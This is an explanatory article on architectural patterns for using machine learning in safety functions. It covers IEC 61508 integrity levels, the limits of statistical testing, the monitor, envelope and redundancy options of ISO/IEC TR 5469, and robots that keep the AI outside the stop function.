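# Architectural patterns for using machine learning in safety functions

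## What is a safety function, and why is machine learning hard to admit into one?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment that has to act, such as a light beam that cuts a press's power when a hand crosses it, as opposed to a fence around the press. The light beam protects people only if a sensor, some logic and a switch all work when the hand arrives, so engineers need grounds for believing that they will. The main reference for such grounds is IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Process plants, machinery, railways and road vehicles have their own standards based on it.

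Many machines that these standards cover already use machine learning, in which a program's behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Using it in the parts that protect people is harder because of how engineers define, grade and prove that protection.

### Safety functions and how they fail

A robot arm might stack crates on a factory floor while a laser scanner near the ground measures distances all round it. When something the width of a leg comes within two metres, a small controller opens a pair of relays and the motors lose power. The hazardous event is the arm striking a person. The safe state is the arm at a standstill with its power off. The safety function is the whole job of detecting the leg, deciding to act and stopping the arm before the person can reach it.

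In IEC 61508, a safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, keeps that definition for systems that contain AI. Each hazardous event therefore needs its own safety function, including, for example, a crate slipping from the gripper. The software that decides where the next crate goes is ordinary control, separate from these safety functions.

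Safety functions can fail randomly or systematically. A random failure, such as a relay contact welding shut after years of switching, affects a single robot, and engineers can estimate how often it happens from experience with thousands of similar relays. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the procedures removes it. For example, if the programmer worked out the stopping distance for an empty gripper, every robot of that model will stop too late whenever it carries a full crate.

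Software failures are systematic. A program does not wear out, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and its faults are present from the first day. Probability still has a place in judging software, and Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual terminology misleading on this point. A given fault always shows itself on the same input, but nobody knows when that input will next occur. The same is true of a trained neural network with fixed weights. An identical image gives an identical answer, but nobody knows which image will come next.

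Engineers' two standard defences against failure are self-testing and duplication. Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that a monitor detects in time for action. If a self-test would reveal 90 out of 100 dangerous relay failures before anyone next walked up to the arm, its coverage is 90%. Duplication is why the robot has two relays, but it helps only to the extent that the copies fail independently. A voltage spike that welds both relays at once is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes supposedly separate channels fail together. Two copies of the same program share every systematic fault, so running both gives no protection against those faults.

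### Integrity levels

The robot's stop function has to be more reliable the more often people approach and the more badly the arm could hurt them. IEC 61508 expresses this requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the following numerical targets.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
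|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an event that requires the function to act. "Low demand" means fewer than one a year on average, which is typical of an emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant. In Lundteigen's worked example, a function with a failure probability of 0.005 (SIL 2) may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the function reduces the expected frequency of the hazard from once a year to once every 200 years. People walk up to the robot several times a shift, so its stop function belongs in the right-hand column.

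These figures suit random hardware failures best. They do not account for every type of failure, which Lundteigen gives as one reason the standard has levels as well as numbers. Nobody can look up the failure rate of a design mistake, so the standard relies on working methods that make mistakes rare and easy to find. Each SIL also sets how much care developers must take. For software, the standard highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every level, and at SIL 3 and 4 it adds systematic checking of the error-prone parts of the language.

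Other industries use different scales. Road vehicles use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which engineers set by combining how often a situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how severe the harm could be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*). Aircraft use the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. All three scales require stricter development for higher risk, but their criteria differ and there is no exact conversion between them.

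### What goes wrong with a learned channel

Suppose the robot's maker wants to replace the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network trained to detect people. The change is attractive because the scanner stops the arm for a passing trolley as well as for a leg, and it misses a person leaning in above its beam. The camera and network form a learned channel, which means a part of the system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, together with that part's inputs and outputs.

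The scanner's specification might require it to detect any object at least 70 millimetres wide within two metres, in under a tenth of a second. An engineer can test each of those requirements. The network's specification would have to be something like "detect people", and nobody has written down whether that includes someone crouching behind a crate, or an arm in a reflective sleeve at the edge of the picture. Developers use a collection of labelled images instead. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". However, the images contain no individual statements that a tester could trace to individual behaviours, and the network cannot learn what is missing from them.

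Subclause 9.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 lists five verification problems, starting with the absence of a prior specification and the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another. If a conventional program missed people in dark overalls against a dark wall, an engineer would add a check for that case and test that check alone. With a network, the engineer adds images of dark overalls and retrains, and the new weights affect every other case too. The network may get better at detecting people in dark overalls and worse at detecting people who are kneeling, and the engineer can't discover this by inspecting the weights.

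Test coverage, the third item, is a problem for a related reason. The branches of a conventional program correspond roughly to the cases in its requirements, so a test suite that exercises every branch also tests most of those cases, but a neural network has no such branches. In 2018, Borg and colleagues concluded that the source-code reviews and exhaustive coverage tests of ISO 26262, the automotive standard, do not apply to networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed statements, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that these counts track the properties that matter.

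The last two items concern behaviour in use. A network's output can look random even though the calculation is deterministic, because input changes too small for a person to notice can alter the answer. Operating conditions also drift away from the training data. If the factory changes its lighting or uniforms, or a technician installs a newer camera model, a network that passed its tests can perform worse months later even though no component has broken.

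Engineers can design a self-test for each of a relay's few failure modes, such as stuck open or stuck closed, but they have no agreed list of failure modes for a trained network. When a network overlooks a person, the processor is working and the software is running as built, so a conventional self-test finds nothing. Most classifiers attach a score to each answer, but that score can be close to its maximum when the answer is wrong. An alarm on low scores will catch only the mistakes that score low. It is therefore hard to determine what share of mistakes a monitor can catch.

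Safety specialists raised some of these complaints when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. As Lundteigen recounts, they objected that software was less transparent than relays and that its faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer them, and it set out a disciplined way to specify, write and review code. This worked because people can write a specification for code and then read the code against it, but they can do neither fully for a trained network. Assessors can sometimes argue that a conventional safety program is possibly perfect, meaning that it may have no faults. Bensalem and colleagues see no prospect of making that argument for learned models, whose failures are "too easy to find".

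According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes mature safety standards as either not treating AI or explicitly forbidding it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of IEC 61508. The draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I algorithms, which engineers can develop and review under existing standards. It covers class II algorithms, which need additional methods, only in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III algorithms, for which nobody yet has adequate methods, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs them. Most deep learning models fall into class II or III. The companion specification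 is also unfinished, and the comment period on the committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed only in April 2026.

### Why testing alone does not settle it

None of this would matter much if the maker could run the camera system for long enough and count its failures. That approach is fair in principle, but the amount of testing it requires is the obstacle. Bensalem and colleagues show that a classifier's error rate, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use, is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

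Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n independent hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is where SIL 2 begins in the right-hand column, the maker needs about three million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. SIL 3 requires thirty million failure-free hours. Aircraft flight control, for which Littlewood cites a requirement of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would require three billion. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour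 flight, even 10,000 copies tested simultaneously would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

The targets in the left-hand column are easier to demonstrate. By the same rule, 300 failure-free demands support a claim of less than one failure in 100, and 3,000 support less than one in 1,000. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was required to meet the one-in-1,000 target, and engineers tested it extensively using statistical methods. But each demand has to be independent of the others and typical of real use, so 3,000 video frames of one person walking down one aisle are much closer to one demand than to 3,000.

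A fleet of a thousand robots collects three million hours in about four months, but those hours count only if they resemble the conditions in which the robots will go on working, since a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment. Someone also has to establish that the hours were free of failures. If the network overlooks a person who moves away in time, the robot does not record the event, and finding it means checking the footage by some other method. Butler and Finelli observe that judging whether an answer was correct often takes longer than producing it.

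Fixing a fault in a safety-critical program may introduce a new and worse one. Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last change. Retraining changes a network far more thoroughly than a patch changes a program, so by this reasoning every retraining resets the count to zero, and developers expect to retrain learned components repeatedly.

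Prolonged debugging does not close the gap either. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130, less than a fourfold improvement for nearly twelve times as much testing. Progress slows because testing finds the common faults early and leaves the rare ones. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years. These figures are for ordinary software, but nothing about a learned channel suggests that it would have fewer rare failure cases.

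Testing can therefore support a modest claim for a learned channel, perhaps SIL 1 with a large fleet and a frozen design, and seldom much more. Engineers who still want the camera's abilities can build the robot so that a person being overlooked by the network cannot by itself lead to an injury. They then don't need to show that the network almost never overlooks anyone. In the simplest version, the laser scanner and its relays remain the safety function, and the camera can only slow the arm early when it detects someone approaching. The integrity claim then rests on the scanner, the controller and the relays, whose failure modes engineers know and whose specification fits on a page.

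Borg and colleagues recommended something similar for cars, called safety cage architectures. A supervisor is a component that checks the learned channel and can override, limit or replace its output. Most of the known arrangements depend on one. A supervisor adds credible integrity only if it can do its job without relying on the learned channel's perception of the surroundings. The laser scanner can, because a leg two metres away is easy to measure. A car's supervisor that must distinguish a pedestrian from a drifting plastic bag may need a learned channel of its own.

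## Which arrangements does the guidance recommend?

Subclause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 gives the most general list of ways to build a system around a learned channel. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the subclause starts from the premise that designing an architecture to tolerate failures is preferable to improving the AI alone. Catalogues for cars and aircraft list similar arrangements and a few others.

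### The three options in TR 5469

Suppose the robot's network now sets the arm's speed, fast when the aisle is empty and slow when someone is near.

Under option (a), engineers add a monitor, a switch, and a backup that uses no AI, called the recovery function. The backup could be a second controller that moves the arm at a fixed, slow speed, or it could cut the power. When the monitor detects trouble, the switch disconnects the network and the backup takes over. This has to happen early enough for the backup to work, because an arm swinging a full crate takes time to stop.

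The monitor can compare each image with the training data to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike that data. It can also check the speed command against a known boundary, or use the network's internal activity and its estimate of its own uncertainty. None of these methods is a complete solution. Simple input limits are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when each input has many dimensions, as an image does, and the network's confidence scores are unreliable.

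Under option (b), the network stays in control, but a supervisor lets through only commands from a safe subset, the safety envelope. For example, the supervisor might cap the arm's speed whenever the laser scanner detects anything within two metres. If engineers set the limits too tightly, the arm will behave like the limiter and the network will add nothing. For machines with momentum, the limits must also allow for the delay between a command and its effect.

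Option (c) uses several learned channels for the same job and combines their outputs by voting or some other rule. TR 5469 suggests varying the development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware to keep the channels from making the same mistakes.

According to a note, one of these options is sufficient, but developers can combine them. The robot's maker could therefore both cap the arm's speed and have a backup ready to cut its power.

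TR 5469 also allows the monitor in option (a) to use machine learning, provided that the monitor is independent enough of the main channel to justify this. One of its examples is a simpler second network that developers train on the first network's output and labelled data to predict how far to trust each answer. The independence of such a monitor seems doubtful, since it learns from the channel it checks. Under TR 5469's classification, a learned monitor inside a safety-related system is itself a use of AI that needs justifying, which is not yet possible for class III.

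### What the guidance leaves open

TR 5469 relies on a safety assessment of the whole system to determine how reliable each part must be, and does not assign an integrity level to any of the options. Two manufacturers could both follow option (a), one with a thoroughly tested monitor and a pair of relays, the other with an alarm on low confidence scores and an untested backup. "One of them is sufficient" therefore can't mean sufficient for SIL 2 or any other level.

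The document also has limited force because it is a Technical Report. Ladkin (2024) explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that such reports are purely informative, meaning they contain guidance but no requirements that a manufacturer must meet. Courts may still treat the document as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, so the distinction between guidance and requirements matters less outside the standards committees.

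ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor and companion specification, was still a draft on 30 June 2026, when the consultancy Reynolds & Moore held a webinar on it. Its first part is meant to set requirements, including some on architectures, according to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN.

### Two catalogues for road vehicles

Most of these ideas are older than TR 5469. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the software requirements of ISO 26262 and describes six patterns for cases where developers cannot make a learned component safe enough by careful development alone. Several use what the paper calls a partial specification, such as a programmed rule that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall.

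Their version of the Simplex architecture, which was first developed for control systems, corresponds to option (a). When a learned pedestrian detector reports low confidence, a programmed rule takes over and treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. The rule is too crude for constant use because the car would have to drive as cautiously around bollards as around people. Another pattern compares the detector's output with the partial specification and shuts the function down if they conflict.

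The safety envelope corresponds to option (b). A programmed classifier separates objects from empty space and the car avoids every object, while the learned detector only helps it drive more smoothly. The stated aim is to guarantee safety, with a "zero error rate". That would require a programmed classifier that never misses an object, and the car would have to brake even for harmless objects such as drifting plastic bags.

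The ensemble pattern corresponds to option (c), with different types of model voting on whether something is a pedestrian. In the example, all the models learn from the same data, so a gap in that data would affect every vote. TR 5469 improves on this by recommending that the training data and labelling rules vary too.

The remaining two patterns have no direct counterpart among the three options. In a gated architecture, a programmed rule classifies whatever it can and passes the rest to the learned model. Data harvesting collects the inputs on which the model had low confidence, so that developers can improve the training data later. This may reduce errors over the years, but it does not address an error as the car makes it.

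The newer automotive document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), is a Publicly Available Specification that includes requirements for conformity, which TR 5469 does not have. It treats architecture together with the choice of AI technology and the development process, gives examples of measures, and has a separate clause on safety during operation. Its abstract describes the architectural measures as controlling and mitigating failures. The abstract also covers the evidence for an argument that the whole system is safe, and a manufacturer that picks an arrangement from a list still has to make that argument.

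### The aircraft catalogue

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) begins with patterns that aircraft engineers already used for conventional software. One adds a monitor that can disconnect a complex function or mark its output as invalid. Another adds a backup, but relies on the complex function to detect its own failure and hand over. The paper finds little evidence that learned components can do this, particularly in perception, so it considers the two patterns together. The combination is close to option (a), and aviation's run-time assurance is a developed form of it.

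They then consider what the monitor's designers would need to know. If the monitor watches the inputs, the designers need to understand how the network turns inputs into outputs well enough to predict when it will go wrong. If it watches only the outputs, they need a definition of a safe output that doesn't depend on the network's inputs. A separate sensor could check for conditions that degrade the network's performance, such as poor visibility, but only if engineers know which conditions those are.

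Unlike TR 5469, they discuss integrity levels. In current practice, a monitor and backup developed to DAL A can allow conventional software to be developed to DAL C. They doubt that this applies to learned functions, partly because the monitor would have to detect every failure condition in all operating conditions.

Fenn and colleagues' catalogue also includes input partitioning, in which different channels handle different inputs. In one collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, neural networks produce most of the advice and a lookup table covers the inputs on which the networks perform poorly. Each input goes to only one channel, so nothing corrects that channel's mistakes. Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the arrangement as a single channel, in which every part inherits the full safety requirement. Its main benefit is that the networks need less memory and power than a complete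 table. Salay and Czarnecki's gated architecture also leaves mistakes uncorrected, because the learned model's output is final whenever the programmed rule is inconclusive.

### Value overriding

Two other patterns change the learned channel's output instead of switching the channel off. In value overriding, a safe value replaces a learned estimate that is too uncertain. Groß and colleagues proposed this pattern for self-driving cars in 2022, and Fenn and colleagues illustrate it with the friction between tyres and road.

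Suppose a network estimates the friction coefficient at 0.7, which is typical of dry asphalt. A car travelling at speed v with friction coefficient μ needs a braking distance of about v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, that is 29 metres. If the network's uncertainty is above a set threshold, the override substitutes a worst-case value such as 0.1, which is closer to ice, and the car has to allow 204 metres. If the network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single number, the override picks a value from it that meets a set limit on uncertainty. Adaptive versions tolerate more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky, so the car does not always have to assume the worst case.

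The pattern needs a worst-case value that engineers can establish independently. Friction has a usable one, but when the system is detecting people in the road, the worst case is always that someone is there, and a car that assumed this would never move. The pattern also needs trustworthy uncertainty estimates, and these are least trustworthy when a network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. The adaptive versions must also assess how risky the situation is. This is usually a perception task too, so the method for assuring perception would itself depend on assured perception.

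Fenn and colleagues also object that, in aviation, fail-safe design requires margins for unforeseen adverse conditions, and the adaptive versions give up part of that margin for better performance when conditions appear benign. Small reductions by aircraft, airports and air traffic control can add up until the whole system operates at a higher risk than regulators approved. They conclude that value overriding in its current form is unlikely to be acceptable for functions at the higher DALs.

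### Function modification

Function modification applies a fixed correction to every output. Fenn and colleagues give an example from Schuster and colleagues (2022), who worked on networks that draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object they detect. If the box is too small or slightly to one side, a car might avoid the box and still hit the object. Schuster and colleagues therefore enlarge every box by a factor that depends on how accurate the network's boxes were during development.

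The measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose a predicted box covers exactly the left half of a pedestrian. The shared area is half of the total, so the IoU is 0.5. The far edge of the pedestrian is one and a half box-widths from the centre of the predicted box, which therefore has to grow to three times its width to reach it. For any box that lies flush with one side of an object and falls short of the other, the same geometry gives

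enlargement factor = 2/IoU − 1

Schuster and colleagues proved how little the box can be enlarged and still be guaranteed to contain the object, for all the IoU values they obtained in training. The enlargement factor is 1.5 at an IoU of 0.8 and 19 at an IoU of 0.1.

That guarantee covers badly placed boxes but not missing ones. If the network misses a pedestrian, there is no box to enlarge, and this failure is more serious for collision avoidance. The proof also doesn't cover new images on which the network is less accurate than it ever was in development. Fenn and colleagues suggest combining the pattern with a second detection channel that uses different sensors, or with a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs. They also caution that a false detection can trigger an unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre, which can itself be a hazard.

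### Does TR 5469 fit adaptive control?

Ladkin objects to the view of AI behind TR 5469. In the wording he quotes, a model contains knowledge about the application, and an algorithm queries the model to produce, for example, a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software, like a library or a compiler, and existing safety standards can often deal with it.

Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers, such as the neural network NASA flew in a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s. The network adjusted the controls so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. Such a controller receives information in a form fixed in advance and sends commands to the actuators, and those commands change what the sensors measure next. It does not query a model. Because it is a learned component whose mistakes can cause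 harm directly, it cannot count as ordinary supporting software.

Part of this criticism concerns wording that differs from the published text. The published text describes a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, and a controller's network and weights fit that description well enough. The quotations may come from a draft, since Ladkin (2022), in *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, mentions having written a note on the work in April 2021. The point about feedback still holds, because the document's diagram of an AI system leaves out feedback loops, according to a note in subclause 7.2.

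The three options don't depend on that diagram. Ladkin would put any safety function between the adaptive controller and the actuators, where the switch in option (a) and the limiter in option (b) also have to go. Subclause 10.2.3 discusses moving systems that respond to commands with a delay.

Controllers that keep learning in operation are harder to fit into these arrangements. A limit on commands still applies however the network changes, but a monitor tuned to the network's original behaviour may stop working, and copies that learn separately may come to differ so much that voting between them is of little use. TR 5469's classification table allows learning in operation only for AI that cannot affect a safety function. A controller that keeps learning might meet that condition if it sits behind an independent limiter.

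Ladkin expects the safety function to take its inputs from the same model of the surroundings as the controller. If that model misses an obstacle, the controller will steer towards it and the safety function will not intervene. The patterns below differ in how exposed they are to this problem.

| Pattern | What engineers have to trust | What it needs to know about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI backup with detection and switching | The monitor, the switch and the backup | Whether the learned channel is wrong or outside familiar conditions, and whether the backup can still reach a safe state |
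| Supervisor that restricts commands | The limits, and the measurements behind them | The machine's own state, and the position of anything it could hit |
| Redundant learned channels with voting | The voter, and that most channels will not fail together | Only what the channels themselves perceive, so a shared mistake goes unnoticed |
| Gated architecture or input partitioning | The routing rule, and each channel on its own inputs | Which channel is suitable for the present input |
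| Value overriding | The uncertainty estimate and the worst-case value | How bad the quantity could be and, in adaptive versions, how risky the situation is |
| Function modification | That the network detects the object, and places its box no worse than in development | Nothing further in operation, but the true positions of objects during development |

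## What is gained by keeping AI outside the safety function?

In the most conservative arrangement, the learned channel only runs the process, and a separate safety function built from conventional parts stops the process when someone is in danger. The crate-stacking robot would follow this pattern if a neural network planned the arm's movements and the laser scanner, small controller and relays stayed the same.

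### An arm in a truck trailer

KUKA's *Robots Unload Truck Trailers, Streamline Warehousing at 3PL Company* (2026) describes an installation of this kind at the warehousing company States Logistics Services. Software from Contoro Robotics controls a KUKA industrial arm that unloads cartons from truck trailers. Cameras and other sensors locate the walls and the cartons, and the software generates hundreds of collision-free paths to suit each carton's size, position, condition and weight. According to KUKA, the robot also learns from previous cartons how to grasp the next one, so its behaviour changes as it works.

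A portable fence closes off the trailer opening, and the robot stops automatically if anyone breaches the fence's magnetic lock. Stopping the robot this way doesn't require recognising a person or predicting where the arm will go next.

Where workers often need to reach into the robot's work area, a safety laser scanner can replace the fence. Robotics & Automation News (2019) describes a product in which the scanner sends its signals to a dedicated safety controller. The controller slows or stops the robot depending on how close the worker is, so the worker can insert or remove a workpiece.

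The current standard for such installations is ISO 10218, and new editions of both its parts came out in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that an annex to the second part lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot installation with a default integrity level. For a protective stop, such as the one the fence or scanner triggers, the default is SIL 2, or performance level d on the machinery industry's own scale from a to e. Designers can depart from the default if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. The standard has been harmonised in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

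These levels attach to the safety functions, and a planner that has no part in them needs no level of its own. A calculation by Siemens for an emergency stop shows how much that saves. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give its results in dangerous failures per hour:

| Part of the stop function | Dangerous failures per hour |
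|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button and its monitoring | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors (heavy-duty relays) that cut the power | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is within the SIL 3 range. It does not include a term for the software that moves the machine, so replacing that software with a neural network would not change it. Testing a learned channel to demonstrate the same figure would take about 240 million failure-free hours, by the rule of three.

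### What separation requires

The calculation holds only if the network cannot interfere with the stop. If the planner and the safety logic share a processor, for example, a planner stuck in a heavy computation can delay the stop command. The simplest remedy is to run the safety logic on a separate computer. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added a dedicated safety controller to its humanoid robot Digit that steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

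The alternative is partitioning, which uses software to divide one computer into compartments. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 gives a sandbox or a hypervisor as examples. Engineers must verify the partition as carefully as the safety function, because a leak between compartments would defeat the separation. The hardware also matters. Ding and colleagues ran the receiver for their stop signal on a humanoid's own computer, alongside its balancing software, and made no integrity claim for the receiver because that computer is not safety-rated.

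The network must also be unable to change the safety function's settings. It may read whether the scanner has detected someone, but it must not be able to shrink the protective field, lengthen a delay or reset the stop. Scanners with several switchable fields need particular care. If the planner reports that the arm is about to swing left, and the controller uses that report to relax the field on the right, a wrong report leaves the right side unprotected. The controller should choose the field based on safety-rated measurements of the arm's position.

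*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, similarly advises operators to push data out of the control network to AI systems without giving those systems persistent access back in. The agencies are mainly concerned about attackers, but a one-way connection also keeps a faulty model's output away from the safety settings.

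If the planner and the safety function shared sensors, one dirty lens could disable both. In the trailer, cameras and lidar guide the arm, while the stop depends on the lock. Ding and colleagues' humanoid had an onboard lidar that stopped it for obstacles, but they left that stop out of the safety argument. They had not established the lidar's integrity level, diagnostic coverage or independence, and they relied instead on a stop triggered by a light curtain at the edge of the work area.

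Finally, the safety function must be able to stop the motors whatever the network commands. Contactors in the power supply make this possible, because an arm cannot move without power. *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics* (Burn, Short and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for robots that plan with language models and learned skills, in which conventional controllers remain responsible for final execution and safety enforcement. This framework is conceptual and has not yet been built and tested.

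It is harder to give a conventional safety system final authority over a machine that needs power to stay safe. A walking humanoid falls over if a contactor cuts its power, so Ding and colleagues had to rely on the robot's balancing software to bring it to a standstill, which put that software back inside the safety function. They could evaluate the light curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but they claimed no integrity level for the safety function as a whole.

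### How the planner still affects the safety function

Even with complete separation, the planner decides how the arm moves, and this affects the safety function in at least three ways. One is the distance at which the scanner has to detect a person. Ding and colleagues use the formula from the standard ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the detection boundary and the hazard. K is the speed of approach, 1,600 millimetres per second for someone walking. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a body part can get past the boundary before the sensor responds. If the arm stops within 0.5 seconds of detection, S is 800 millimetres plus C. If the planner makes the arm swing a heavier crate faster and stopping takes 0.9 seconds, S is 1,440 millimetres plus C. Engineers therefore have to calculate the distance for the highest speed and heaviest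 load the planner could choose, or add a safety function that limits the speed.

Another is the demand rate. Suppose that the scanner and relays fail to stop the arm once in 1,000 demands, and that the planner keeps the arm so far from the aisle that a demand arises only once in ten years:

0.1 demands a year × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

A retrained planner might then find a quicker route along the edge of the aisle, which raises the rate to ten demands a year:

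10 demands a year × 0.001 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one in 100 years

Accidents are now 100 times as frequent, although nobody has touched the scanner or the relays.

The low-demand rating also stops applying, because it covers fewer than one demand a year, so engineers have to switch to the targets in failures per hour. The low-demand rating relies on regular tests that usually reveal a broken part before anyone needs it. If a single part breaks at a rate of λ per year and is tested every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With yearly tests, a probability of 0.001 means that λ is 0.002, or one breakdown in 500 years. At ten demands a year, a person will nearly always encounter the broken part before the tester does, so the accident rate approaches λ. Multiplying ten demands a year by 0.001 gives one accident in 100 years, which is too pessimistic for breakdowns,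 where the true figure is closer to one in 500 years. The 100-year figure is right for failures that depend on the situation, such as a dark coat that the scanner misses on one approach in 1,000.

Shared workspaces usually need those targets anyway. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran a robot with learned controllers on an electric-motor production line, where a worker had to load or unload it every 12 to 15 minutes. That is 32 to 40 approaches per eight-hour shift, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 a year.

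The third effect is contactor wear. Engineers derive a contactor's failure rate from the number of switching cycles it lasts, so a planner that causes twice as many stops halves the contactor's expected life in years. A failure rate claimed per hour therefore still depends on an assumed maximum number of stops.

TR 5469 assigns usage level D to AI that has no effect on a safety function, and level C to AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for example by changing the demand rate. At level D, existing methods of risk reduction are enough for any class of AI, even if it keeps learning in operation, as the trailer robot does. At level C, they are enough only for class I.

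Most deep learning planners seem to fall under level C because they determine where the arm goes, which affects how often it has to stop for someone. Developers can strengthen the case for level D by removing the planner's influence on the stop function. To do this, they can rate the stop function in failures per hour, set the scanner's distance for the arm's worst case, and have the safety controller shut the robot down for inspection if stops exceed the assumed number. They can then claim the full integrity of the conventional function, which for a robot's protective stop would normally be SIL 2 and could be SIL 3.

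### Hazards that a conventional sensor cannot recognise

That claim covers only the hazardous event that engineers designed the function for. In the trailer, the fence protects people from the moving arm. KUKA mentions that a person may have to correct a badly shifted load. Stopping the arm does not hold up a leaning wall of cartons, and the lock cannot detect one.

Burn and colleagues discuss a harder case, dismantling electric-vehicle batteries, which can hold residual charge and flammable electrolyte. A learned controller that cuts in the wrong place could start a fire while the scanner's field is empty. A force limit would prevent some of these mistakes, but a light cut in the wrong place could stay below it. Preventing that cut would require recognising the right place, which is the perception task assigned to the learned channel.

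Conventional sensors also stop the machine when there is no danger. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, has demonstrated a camera system called PROTECT that distinguishes people from automated vehicles, so that a robot can keep running at full speed beside a vehicle. Non-AI motion detection provides an extra layer of protection for people who are partly hidden or look unfamiliar, for instance in protective clothing. Designers have to decide whether the camera can overrule the motion detection. If it can't, passing vehicles will stop the robot too, but if it can, the camera is part of the safety function and needs an integrity level.

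Suppliers are already moving AI into the safety function. NVIDIA promotes cameras that form a virtual fence around forklifts loading trailers and advertises fewer false stops and higher throughput. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. Agility's deployed humanoid robots still work behind physical barriers, but the company is building NVIDIA's safety platform into its system for detecting people.

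Instead of fencing off their robot, Kim and colleagues used a neural network to slow or stop it when workers approached. They ran the system for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Even if the network made no dangerous mistakes in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of only about 0.6 dangerous failures per hour, while SIL 2 requires fewer than one per million hours.

### How people come to rely on a function that has no safety rating

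When developers openly put AI into a safety function, an assessor can at least ask for evidence. But a system can also come to rely on AI for safety without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the robot's maker adds a camera that slows the arm early when someone approaches, only to avoid abrupt stops. Demands on the scanner fall from 10 a year to 0.1. At the next safety review, an engineer sees the lower figure in the log and concludes that the scanner needs only a low-demand rating.

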